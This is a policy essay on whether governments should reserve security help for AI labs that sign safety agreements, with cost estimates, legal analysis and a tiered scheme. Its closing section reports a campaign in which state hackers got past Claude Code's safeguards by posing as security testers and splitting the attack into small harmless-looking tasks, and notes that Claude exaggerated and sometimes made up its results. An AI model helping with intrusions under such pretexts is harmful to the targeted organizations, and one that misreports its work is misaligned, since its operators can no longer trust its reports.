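In the earlier example, government help reduced a leading lab's yearly risk of theft from 10% to 8%, and a theft cost the lab $20 billion. If the same theft would cost the country $200 billion, refusing to help raises the country's expected loss by 2% of that, or $4 billion a year. The $200 billion is an invented figure, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real loss, which would depend on what the thief did with the model and how soon newer models overtook it.

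The gain from the government keeping its word is even harder to estimate. It comes mostly from keeping other labs in the agreement, since they may leave if they see an outsider getting the same help. If giving in to one outsider raised the yearly chance of the agreement collapsing by 10 percentage points, a collapse would have to cost the country more than $40 billion for refusal to make sense. That's possible if the agreement lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

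Officials also have personal reasons to give in and help a lab that stays out. After a theft, a congressional committee would ask who had known about the danger and why nobody warned the lab. A committee would probably not summon an official for helping a lab that hadn't signed up.

Withholding help is also an inefficient punishment. In the example, it costs the lab $400 million a year in expected losses and the country ten times as much.

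Governments do sometimes refuse help when the damage stays with the person refused. In 2010, firefighters from South Fulton, Tennessee, let Gene Cranick's house burn down because he hadn't paid a $75 annual fee. They came out only when the fire threatened a neighbor who had paid. A stolen model, by contrast, puts other people at risk from the start. South Fulton later agreed to fight fires for nonpayers and charge them $3,500 a call, which preserved a reason to pay the fee without letting houses burn.

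### Duties to warn a target

American policy already leans toward warning whoever is under attack. In February 2013, President Obama signed Executive Order 13636, which directed officials to produce unclassified reports on cyber threats to specific targets and to set up a process for sending them to those targets quickly. The order reserved classified reports for critical infrastructure companies authorized to receive them. It allowed for the protection of sources and investigations but made no exception for companies that had displeased the government.

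The FBI's policy is to notify victims of hacking, though agents can hold back a warning that would expose a source or spoil an investigation. But in 2017 the Associated Press interviewed nearly 80 Americans whom Russian hackers had targeted and found that the FBI had warned only two of them. A senior official told the AP that the bureau had to prioritize because there were so many targets. Two years later, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's records of its notifications were incomplete and unreliable.

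CISA warned organizations more than 1,200 times in 2023 that ransomware gangs were in their networks, hoping to reach them before the gangs locked their files. Congress has given the agency power to subpoena internet providers for the names of critical infrastructure companies with vulnerable systems, and CISA must tell each company it identifies this way within seven days. Since CISA already tracks down unidentified companies to warn them, it would find it awkward to keep quiet about a plot against a famous AI lab. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre runs a free warning service that any British organization can join.

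None of this gives a lab a right to a warning. Executive Order 13636, like NSPM-11, created no rights that a company could enforce in court. A 2015 directive gives intelligence agencies a firmer duty to warn, but it covers people facing murder, serious injury or kidnapping, so the theft of a model wouldn't trigger it. An agency could therefore stay silent about an attack on a lab that hasn't signed an agreement without breaking these rules, provided it could cite the need to protect a source or an investigation. It would find it harder to justify announcing in advance that it would stay silent because the lab hadn't signed.

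### How the government treats a company it is punishing

NSPM-11 orders agencies to cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against Trump's AI policy, but Section 3(b) lets them make exceptions of up to one year where a relationship is necessary for national security. The White House listed "threat intelligence sharing" among the permitted purposes. The agency's head must report each exception in writing to two of the President's advisers within 30 days.

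The wording doesn't specify who would share intelligence with whom, so the exception may mainly concern companies that supply warnings to the government. It is also optional, but the drafters expected that an agency might want intelligence sharing to continue with a company it was otherwise cutting off.

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, treats threat intelligence sharing as one of the memorandum's incentives and the loss of contracts as its main penalty. Neither he nor Horowitz mentions the loss of security help as a penalty in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

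The drafters almost certainly had Anthropic in mind. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said there was "no other interpretation". Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

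The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but it kept working with the blacklisted company. By April it was using the Mythos Preview model, two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had personally approved continuing to supply the agency. Intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run competing models, and Mythos could run on older ones. The contract then being finalized barred the model from processing Americans' data, and it reportedly left out the "any lawful use" wording that earlier talks had failed over. So the company seems to have got better terms from the NSA than the Pentagon had offered it.

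In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. In August, a recently departed senior official told reporters that giving up Mythos would have meant "unilateral disarmament" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Other parts of the military did pull away from Anthropic, though not consistently. In July the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and command software by 1 September, but a month later it said they could leave everything in place for now, according to *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language summary of American reporting. The summary adds that the military says it has replaced Claude almost entirely with other advanced models. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed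 the blacklist in September, but *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

The pattern suggests that the government could shun Anthropic only where it had a substitute. This is only indirect evidence about security help, because the NSA was acting mostly as a customer. No public account, including the NSA's December statement reported by Lotz, shows whether the agency warned Anthropic about spies or tested its defenses during the dispute. Anthropic also hadn't turned down a safety agreement, since the dispute was about military use of its models.

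The reasoning does apply to security help. Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could harm the country in the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Officials who believe this have a strong reason to help protect the company's models, whatever they think of its management.

In June, however, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 as a result, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The government was evidently willing to give up something its own spies valued. But the NSA may still have been able to use earlier versions, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. A lab could reasonably conclude that a refusal to help wouldn't last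 long.

### Reasons a refusal might hold

The government doesn't have enough experts to help everyone. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to run red-team tests on the top models. If one team is free this quarter and six labs want it, five will have to wait. An official can leave an outside lab exposed without openly refusing to help it, by putting the labs that signed at the front of the line.

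When security experts are scarce, a team that doesn't test an outside lab can test a member instead, so refusing the outsider costs the country much less than it would if the team sat idle. Suppose a test would cut an outsider's yearly risk of theft by 0.5 percentage points and a member's by 0.4, and a theft from either lab would cost the country $200 billion. Testing the member instead of the outsider would then add $200 million to the country's expected yearly losses, while leaving the team idle would add $1 billion. But a phone call to warn a lab takes very little staff time, so a shortage of experts can't justify withholding it. Congress could also end the shortage by paying for more teams.

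An agency can also credibly refuse to help an outside lab whose security is poor. If foreign hackers are already reading the lab's email, a secret warning sent there could reach them and expose the warning's source. The lab has no reason to think the agency is bluffing, because the agency would be withholding the report to protect itself. However, the agency would have to refuse a member with equally poor security for the same reason. It could also still brief one person from the lab in the agency's own building, or send a tear-line, a version of the report that leaves out how the information was obtained.

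The government can also refuse a lab whose models are two years behind without much worry, because a thief would gain little that isn't already available. It can even more easily refuse a lab that publishes its weights. These refusals are believable, but they give the government hardly any influence over the labs an agreement most needs.

### Warning everyone and reserving the services

A workable rule is to give emergency warnings to every lab and reserve continuing services for those that sign. An emergency warning concerns a specific attack that an agency knows about and that could succeed soon. Continuing services include red-team exercises, personnel vetting, regular briefings and time with analysts.

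The leading lab's example shows why the two differ. Help reduces that lab's yearly risk of theft by two percentage points. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that the NSA learns of an attack in progress on the lab, and that a prompt warning cuts the chance of theft in that case by 50 percentage points. Warnings then account for 1.5 of the two points, and services account for the other 0.5.

| What the government withholds | Extra chance of theft | Expected national loss |
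|---|---|---|
| All help, for a year | 2 points | $4 billion |
| Services only, for a year | 0.5 points | $1 billion |
| A warning, once it knows of an attack | 50 points | $100 billion |

In January, a threat to withhold all help appears to put $4 billion at stake. If the NSA finds an intruder in June, keeping quiet puts $100 billion at stake, and the lab knows that officials will decide then whether to warn it. Withholding only services, such as workshops, puts the government under less pressure to give in, because no single cancellation makes a theft likely.

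The rule has a drawback, because help that is easier to refuse is also worth less to the lab. Services alone would save the lab $100 million a year in expected losses, less than the $150 million it would spend to take part in the earlier example. Some of that cost may be for handling classified warnings, so the services might still be worthwhile, but a government that reserves only services for members would probably have to improve them or make them cheaper to use. It could also reserve help that the lab would otherwise buy. An outsider that pays a private firm $10 million for a test that members get free is worse off by that amount, but its defenses are nearly as good as a member's.

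Services can also lead to warnings. If a member lets government analysts compare its network data with secret intelligence, they may find an intruder nobody would otherwise have noticed. An outsider that shares no data won't get that warning, because officials won't know about the intruder. Officials will find it much easier not to search a company's network than to stay silent about an intruder they have found, although a theft would do the same damage either way.

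Some help falls between the two categories. A warning is of little use to an outside lab that can't remove the intruder, and some labs may not know how. Agencies should probably help until the intruder is out and leave the longer work of rebuilding the network to the lab. Otherwise a lab could stay out of the agreement and still receive most of the services as emergency help. South Fulton's solution, a large bill afterward, might work too, but the agencies would need legal authority to charge it.

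Several of Schelling's ideas could help the government keep its word about refusing services to a lab that stays out. He observed that a large threat is more believable when it is divided into smaller ones, because carrying out the first few shows that the rest will follow. An agency could refuse the lab a training session, then a place in a joint exercise, before anyone has to decide whether to refuse a full test of the lab's defenses. It could also publish the rule in advance, so that giving in would visibly break it.

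Congress could make the rule harder to reverse by writing it into law. Nguyen argues that legislation would turn NSPM-11 into a "clear, credible commitment", though the provisions at issue mainly covered testing, accountability and surveillance, and none covered excluding labs. A law can still contain waivers, which officials would be tempted to use in a crisis. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who also contributed to the article, sees a gap between the memorandum's wording and what people believe the administration will do. Such a gap would weaken a reward scheme, because a lab has to believe both that members will get the services and that outsiders won't.

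### The most dangerous outsider is the hardest to refuse

A country loses more when its government refuses to help a lab if the lab's models are more valuable or if the government could have removed more of the risk. The figures below assume that the government withholds all help, and they use the same invented national loss for every leading lab.

| Outsider | Extra yearly theft risk | National loss from a theft | Yearly cost of refusing |
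|---|---|---|---|
| Small lab with older models and poor defenses | 5 points | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Leading lab with excellent defenses | 0.5 points | $200 billion | $1 billion |
| Leading lab with ordinary defenses | 2 points | $200 billion | $4 billion |
| Leading lab with poor defenses | 5 points | $200 billion | $10 billion |

The government would find it hardest to refuse help to a lab with some of the best models in the world and weak security. That lab's signature would also be the most valuable, particularly if the agreement covers security. A lab with good security that stays out for some other reason is easier to refuse, which seems unfair and might discourage labs from improving their security.

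A lab probably wouldn't weaken its own defenses to strengthen its bargaining position, because it would lose billions in a theft. But expecting government help could affect smaller decisions. Suppose a security measure costs $150 million a year and cuts a leading lab's theft risk by one percentage point. That saves the lab $200 million in expected losses, so the lab buys it. If the lab expects free government warnings to stop half of those thefts anyway, the measure saves only $100 million, so the lab doesn't buy it. The country then loses half a percentage point of protection, worth $1 billion a year. Giving warnings to every lab would tempt members as well as outsiders to skip such measures.

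## What conditions can be attached

If free warnings tempt labs to skip security measures, a government has reason to ask for something in return. Its conditions could range from just keeping classified warnings secret to holding back a new model until outsiders have tested it. Conditions that help an agency protect the lab will be easier for the agency to justify and enforce.

### From handling secrets to safety pledges

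The table starts with the conditions most closely connected to the help.

| Condition | Reason to attach it to security help | How an agency could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe handling of secrets | A leak could cost the government its source | Access records and inspections |
| A minimum security level | An intruder in the lab's network could read the warnings | Tests and audits |
| Incident reporting | News of one break-in helps the agency warn other labs | With difficulty, since it may never learn of a break-in that a lab hides |
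| Outside security audits | Labs may overrate their own security | The auditor's report |
| Safety commitments unrelated to theft | The help is simply a reward | It depends on the commitment, and often on someone's opinion |

A requirement to keep briefings confidential is easy to defend, since nobody would expect the NSA to keep briefing a lab whose staff posted its warnings online. Requiring a minimum level of security is almost as easy to defend, but it could exclude the labs that most need help. An agency could instead accept a lab's plan to reach that level by set deadlines, and help a weak lab repair its network before sending it any secret documents.

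Incident reporting is harder to enforce because a lab may prefer to keep a theft quiet. The lab couldn't be sure of hiding it, though, since the NSA might learn of the theft by intercepting the thief's messages. The agency should penalize only concealment, because labs would stop reporting break-ins if they lost help whenever they did.

Good evidence supports requiring outside audits. Mitch and colleagues report that the US health department at first relied mostly on hospitals and insurers to assess their own compliance with HIPAA, the law that protects patients' records. When the department began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations. The Pentagon also let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Outside checks can fail too. Some scanning tools used to certify companies that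 handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

Safety commitments are the hardest conditions to attach to security help. Rosen and Covino, for instance, want the White House to secure voluntary commitments from AI companies to spend part of their computing power on automating safety and security research, but they keep this proposal separate from the NSA's help. If the NSA did link the two, it might stop vetting a lab's engineers because the lab had spent 3 percent of its computing power on such research instead of the promised 5 percent. A foreign spy would then find it easier to get a job there, and the research would still be short of computing power. The NSA's network specialists would also have to decide what counts as safety research, which isn't their field.

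Some safety work has a security purpose. A model that can help design a biological weapon needs more protection than one that can't, and an agency can't tell which kind it is protecting unless someone tests the model. An agency could therefore justify asking for the results of dangerous-capability tests. It would struggle to justify making a delayed release a condition of its help, since the weights are just as easy to steal during the delay.

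### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they exchange technical information about cyber threats with the government or each other. Under section 1507(h) of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, nothing in the act permits a federal agency to share "cyber threat indicators" with a company only if the company provides indicators in return, or to make a grant, contract or purchase depend on the company providing them.

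For example, the NSA couldn't cite the act as authority for withholding hackers' internet addresses from a lab until the lab supplied some too.

Congress worded this as a rule for interpreting the act, so it may not ban such exchanges under other laws. The same section doesn't affect agencies' contracts with companies or prohibit new sharing arrangements. An agency with separate legal authority could argue that a lab had agreed to the exchange by contract. Lawyers might disagree, and a cautious agency would avoid relying on that argument.

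The restriction is narrow. It doesn't apply to red-team tests, personnel vetting, counterintelligence work or advice on guarding buildings, because none of these is an indicator. The act also doesn't change agencies' power to protect classified information. Agencies can still ask for safe handling, since the U.S. Code requires companies that receive indicators to follow any lawful restrictions set by whoever shared them. An agency could also ask for audits, security levels and safety commitments without violating the restriction, because these aren't indicators either.

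Incident reporting carries the most legal risk, because a report on a break-in usually contains indicators. An agency could reduce the risk by offering red-team tests and vetting only to labs that report incidents, while sending indicators to labs whether or not they report.

The act was still in force at the start of December 2026, but it was due to expire on 11 December under a stopgap funding bill covered in DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). It first expired on 30 September 2025. On 12 November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*, and an appropriations law later extended it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress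 Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) doesn't count the final extension as a lapse, so the second gap presumably came just after 30 January.

The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the act for ten years, but the Senate version wouldn't, as Starks reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

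If the act lapses again, the restriction on conditions lapses with it. Agencies would gain little, because they would still need another law to authorize the exchange. Labs would lose more. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the 2025 lapse removed protections against lawsuits, public-records requests and antitrust claims, as well as limits on how regulators can use what a company shares. Information that a lab shared before a lapse stays protected.

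The Constitution also limits what conditions the government can attach. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that American groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't use the money to control the groups' speech outside the program. The case concerned funding, and a court might treat security help differently. Still, requiring a lab to run a test would be legally safer than requiring it to endorse a safety policy in public.

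### What defense suppliers agree to

The Pentagon already has a standard agreement for sharing threat information with its suppliers, through the program that DCISE runs day to day. Until April 2024, only contractors with security clearances could join, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DoD Expands Contractor Cybersecurity Information Sharing Program* (2024). The Department of Defense (2024) then opened the program to every contractor whose own unclassified computer systems handle "covered defense information", meaning sensitive but unclassified military information.

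The eCFR's *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* sets out the terms. Most of them concern safe handling:

- The company may share the government's information only with US citizens on its staff who need it. The Pentagon can approve exceptions case by case.
- It may not pass the information to another company without written permission, even if that company's staff have clearances, or build it into products it sells.
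- To receive classified warnings electronically, it needs a facility clearance at Secret level or above, approved storage, and access to the Pentagon's secure communications.
- It doesn't have to act on any warning.
- Either side can leave at any time, but both must go on protecting what they received.

The Pentagon requires incident reporting through its contracts, whether or not a contractor joins the sharing program. Contractors must report any cyber incident that affects covered defense information within 72 hours of discovering it, and keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days. The Pentagon encourages program members to send in indicators but doesn't require it. A lab without a defense contract would have no such reporting duty, so a security partnership would need its own clause requiring incident reports.

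The suppliers' agreement wouldn't suit an AI lab as written. Members may use the information only on American systems that handle covered defense information or support critical military operations. If a lab's model weights sit on servers that do neither, the lab would need written permission to use a warning to protect them. The citizens-only rule would exclude many of the lab's engineers. A lab that sells an AI security tool also couldn't train it on the government's warnings.

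### Faster customs checks for secure importers

The Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) is closer to a reward scheme. Importers, shipping companies and others that move cargo can choose to join. They get easier treatment at the border if they meet security standards for staff, buildings, containers and computers. The U.S. Code sets out three tiers.

| Tier | What customs officials check | Benefits |
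|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background and documents, within 90 days where practicable | A slightly lower risk score |
| 2 | Security on site, including abroad, within a further year where practicable | Lower scores, fewer cargo examinations and priority when searches are needed |
| 3 | Sustained security above the Tier 2 standard | Still fewer examinations, faster release of cargo and a place in joint exercises |

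Tier 1 members aren't immune to inspection, because the discount on their risk scores can't exceed 20 percent of the score at which customs treats a shipment as high-risk. If that threshold were 100, a shipment that would have scored 115 could drop to 95 and avoid the high-risk label, but one that would have scored 130 would still be high-risk at 110.

Under the U.S. Code, customs can withdraw some or all of a member's benefits if its security falls below the requirements. A member that knowingly gives false information faces suspension or expulsion, and customs may publish its name. A member has 90 days to appeal a loss of benefits and 30 days to appeal a penalty for false information. The government must decide either appeal within 180 days. Congress also ordered a one-year trial of private inspectors, but the government kept the final decision on whether a member had passed.

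It is less clear how well CTPAT prevents crime. In October 2024, 18 years after writing the program into law, Congress ordered its auditors to examine five years of security incidents and find out whether members were involved and how many had kept their status afterward.

When customs suspends an importer from CTPAT, inspectors open more of its containers and may catch more smugglers, whereas a lab that the NSA suspends becomes easier to steal from. CTPAT's tiers, deadlines and appeals are still worth copying, but a suspended lab should keep the help it needs to repair its security.

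### How RAND compares compliance regimes

Mitch and colleagues studied security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care, and used them to design three regimes for AI labs. They compared these with a fourth approach in which labs regulate themselves and the government offers help.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood that labs comply | Burden on labs |
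|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards required by law | High | High | Heavy |
| Security authorization for labs whose models federal agencies use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

NSPM-11 fits the last row. Attaching security conditions to the help would move it toward the second row, in which a lab joins voluntarily but can lose its authorization if its security weakens. Mitch and colleagues point out that the threat of losing a privilege works only if companies think the privilege is worth the burden of complying. Some defense suppliers, for instance, can decide that classified work isn't worth that burden.

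The ratings are informed judgments. RAND had too little public data on how secure companies become under each regime to say which works best, and it interviewed few current employees of AI labs.

The industry cases are more useful for showing how regimes go wrong. The number of staff investigating HIPAA violations fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and was as low as 60 at one point, while reported incidents rose substantially. If a government requires audits but can't read the reports, the audits only add paperwork. Regulators rarely used their harshest penalties, and usually gave a company a deadline to fix the problem first. That approach would suit AI labs too.

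### A scheme in three tiers

The scheme below is one way to put these lessons together. Emergency warnings stay outside it, so every lab gets them.

| Tier | Help | Conditions | Evidence | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private unclassified warnings, a named NSA contact and training | Safe handling, plus a security contact who can respond at any hour | A signed agreement and the lab's own security assessment | Every second anniversary of signing |
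| 2 | Classified briefings, personnel vetting and a short red-team test each year | Tier 1 terms, a facility clearance, SL3 security or an approved plan to reach it within a year, incident reports within 72 hours, and dangerous-capability tests | An outside security audit and the results of both kinds of test | Every anniversary, and after any major change to the lab's systems |
| 3 | Months-long red-team operations, regular time with analysts and joint research | Tier 2 terms, a plan to reach SL4, and a pledge to let outside experts test the safety of each major model before release | A security audit, and a separate report from the safety testers | Every anniversary |

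Because of the 2015 act, a Tier 2 lab that failed to report a break-in could lose vetting and tests but would still receive threat indicators.

If a lab broke a condition, the agency would follow three steps:

1. **Warning.** The agency gives written reasons and a deadline: 30 days for a critical failing and 90 days for a moderate one, as in one of RAND's hypothetical regimes. It can stop sending secrets immediately if they are at risk.
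2. **Suspension.** If the lab misses the deadline, the agency suspends the help connected with the failing. A lab that leaks documents stops receiving them. A lab that fails its audit loses classified deliveries to its own offices, but it keeps the tests and advice that would help it pass.
3. **Return.** The lab shows that it has fixed the problem, and the agency decides within 30 days whether to restore the help. The lab can appeal to an official outside the agency, who has 60 days to rule. The 180 days that CTPAT allows would be too long, because a lab may have replaced its best model by then.

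A lab that knowingly submitted false evidence would lose all tiered help for a year.

### A lab that drops its safety pledge

Suppose a Tier 3 lab passes its security audit in March. In May, after a competitor announces a new model, the lab releases its own without the outside safety test it had promised, though its weights are as well guarded as before.

The agency sends a warning. The lab can stay in Tier 3 by arranging the outside test within 30 days, although the test is much less useful now that the model is public. The lab refuses, so it drops to Tier 2. It loses its regular time with analysts and a long red-team operation planned for the autumn, but keeps its briefings, vetting and yearly test. It can return to Tier 3 once outsiders have tested the released model and the lab has kept its pledge for the next one.

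The earlier example of a leading lab gives a rough sense of how much pressure this creates. Government services other than emergency warnings reduced that lab's yearly risk of theft by 0.5 percentage points. If Tier 3 provides half of that reduction, losing it costs the lab $50 million a year in expected losses. The expected cost to the country is $500 million a year, or only $100 million if the red team moves to another leading lab and cuts that lab's risk by 0.2 percentage points.

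A lab would probably keep a pledge that cost it $30 million a year in outside tests, but drop one that delayed a model by two months and cost it $300 million in sales. Taking away Tier 2 services as well would only double the penalty to $100 million, and it would punish a lab that had met every security condition.

So the scheme can support only safety commitments that place a small burden on labs. A government that wants labs to accept long delays would have to offer something more valuable or require the delays by law.

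### What the government must promise

A lab has to spend money before it receives much help. Suppose it pays $200 million to reach the required security level, and the help is then worth $100 million a year after running costs. The first year is certain, but at the end of each year there is some chance that the government cancels the program. If that chance is 30 percent, the lab can expect the help to last about 3.3 years and bring in $333 million. If it is 60 percent, the expected total is only $167 million, and the lab loses money by joining. (Better security is worth something to the lab even if the program ends, so this somewhat overstates the loss.)

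The suppliers' agreement, which the Pentagon can end at any time, would therefore be a poor model for the higher tiers. The government should commit to a fixed term of perhaps three years and add new conditions only when an agreement is renewed. Publishing a list of grounds for suspension would also reassure labs and make it harder for officials to punish a lab for its politics.

The government also has to commit to providing services, because NSPM-11 doesn't guarantee any. An agreement could specify one red-team test a year and a deadline for each vetting decision. If the agency didn't carry out the test or missed a deadline, the lab's matching obligations would pause. A lab shouldn't have to pay for a new audit to qualify for a test that the government doesn't have the staff to carry out.

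Labs will also want to know who can read their incident reports. Under the eCFR rules, the Pentagon can pass a supplier's information to criminal and counterintelligence investigators, and to others for national security purposes, though it must try to limit the information that identifies the company. An AI lab could ask for a list of recipients that excludes competitors and for a promise that regulators won't use the reports against it. Suppliers are also assured that membership isn't meant to give anyone an unfair advantage in winning Pentagon contracts, and a lab could ask for the same assurance. Without it, a lab that stayed out might suspect it was losing contracts as well as security help.

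Some promises, such as protection from customers' lawsuits, require Congress to act, but labs can't rely completely on it. The 2015 act has lapsed twice, although Starks reports that the Trump administration's top cyber officials wanted a straightforward extension and 35 business groups have asked for a ten-year one.

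## What AI labs can offer in return

Labs also have information that security agencies want. If a foreign hacker uses Claude or ChatGPT, the lab has the hacker's instructions, the model's answers, and records of who opened and paid for the account. A lab that can supply this information has more to bargain with than one that only receives warnings.

### What a lab can see

State employees use chatbots for office work, and those chats can reveal more than their attacks do. In an operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude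 to write briefings on evading European trade controls by routing goods through third countries.

Account records can identify the people involved. When Anthropic investigated distillation by Chinese labs in early 2026, it compared internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata, such as when each request was sent. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

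Labs also receive secrets by accident. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. One Moonshot customer, likely affiliated with the Chinese military according to Anthropic, was using surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to study one person's movements. A request that came through DeepSeek exposed working login details for a Russian government database. An intelligence agency would normally have to hack someone or recruit a source to get such material.

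American agencies can demand account data through legal process, but they first have to know which accounts to ask about, and the lab is usually the one that can tell them.

### A hacking campaign run largely by Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

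The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defenses. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

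Anthropic worked with the authorities during its ten-day investigation, so they knew about the campaign at least a month before the public did.

Some independent security researchers doubted that AI agents could carry out so many steps without human help, or that they did much better than older hacking tools. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, wrote that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Anthropic acknowledged that the group relied mostly on standard open-source tools, and that Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up.

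The doubts about autonomy look weaker a year later. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a September 2026 Google finding that attackers' AI agents broke into a cloud system, then planned and carried out a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. A complaint about evidence holds up better, because the 2025 report gave no internet addresses or malicious files that other companies could look for on their own networks. Anthropic included such details for some cases in 2026.

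### Counting attempts to copy models

OpenAI sent a memo on distillation to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to a Reuters story carried by The News, OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been developing ways around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek staff had written code to collect American models' answers automatically. OpenAI released the memo publicly after raising the problem privately for about a year, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank.

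Eleven days later Anthropic published its own accusation. It counted 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The company didn't say when it began sharing technical indicators with the authorities.

In June, ahead of a hearing on AI, Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The accusation did not become public until about two weeks later, and Alibaba denied it, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date*.

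The September report covered seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals, taking "between May and July" to mean all three months.

| Chinese lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
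| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total number of exchanges for two weeks in July is about 80 times its total in the February report. DeepSeek may have copied far more, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. The July figure may also include ordinary customer questions that DeepSeek forwarded to Claude, and DeepSeek may not have trained on all of them. Outsiders can't check the count because only Anthropic has the logs.

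People also disagree about how much of this counts as theft. Fortune (2026), covering the February accusations, asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Labs routinely distill their own models, so the technique itself isn't suspicious. The fake accounts and hidden routing are better evidence of wrongdoing, but they show more clearly that a company broke Anthropic's rules than how much its models gained.

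Anthropic published the September report two days after the American agencies' distillation advisory, which CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* dates to "earlier this week". The two documents' agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the agencies had drawn on information from the labs.

### The latest threat reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed almost 100 articles under fake names. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5 on its scale of how far an operation spreads, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had shared information on both campaigns with the authorities.

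Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators ran a fake research center whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operators also told their superior that they had got false stories into the news. Their internal reports are valuable evidence of their aims, but people exaggerate to their bosses, so an agency would need to check the claimed successes.

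Journalists partly checked an earlier accusation. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) linked Russian accounts to the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers listed by the institute denied being affiliated with it. The institute rejects OpenAI's account.

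Google can compare what attackers ask its models with what they do to victims. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combined evidence from its AI model, Gemini, with investigations by Mandiant, the Google business that helps companies that have been hacked. The November edition reports that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents. After the attacks it described in September, Google disabled accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards, according to SecurityBrief US. It is unclear what Google told governments beforehand.

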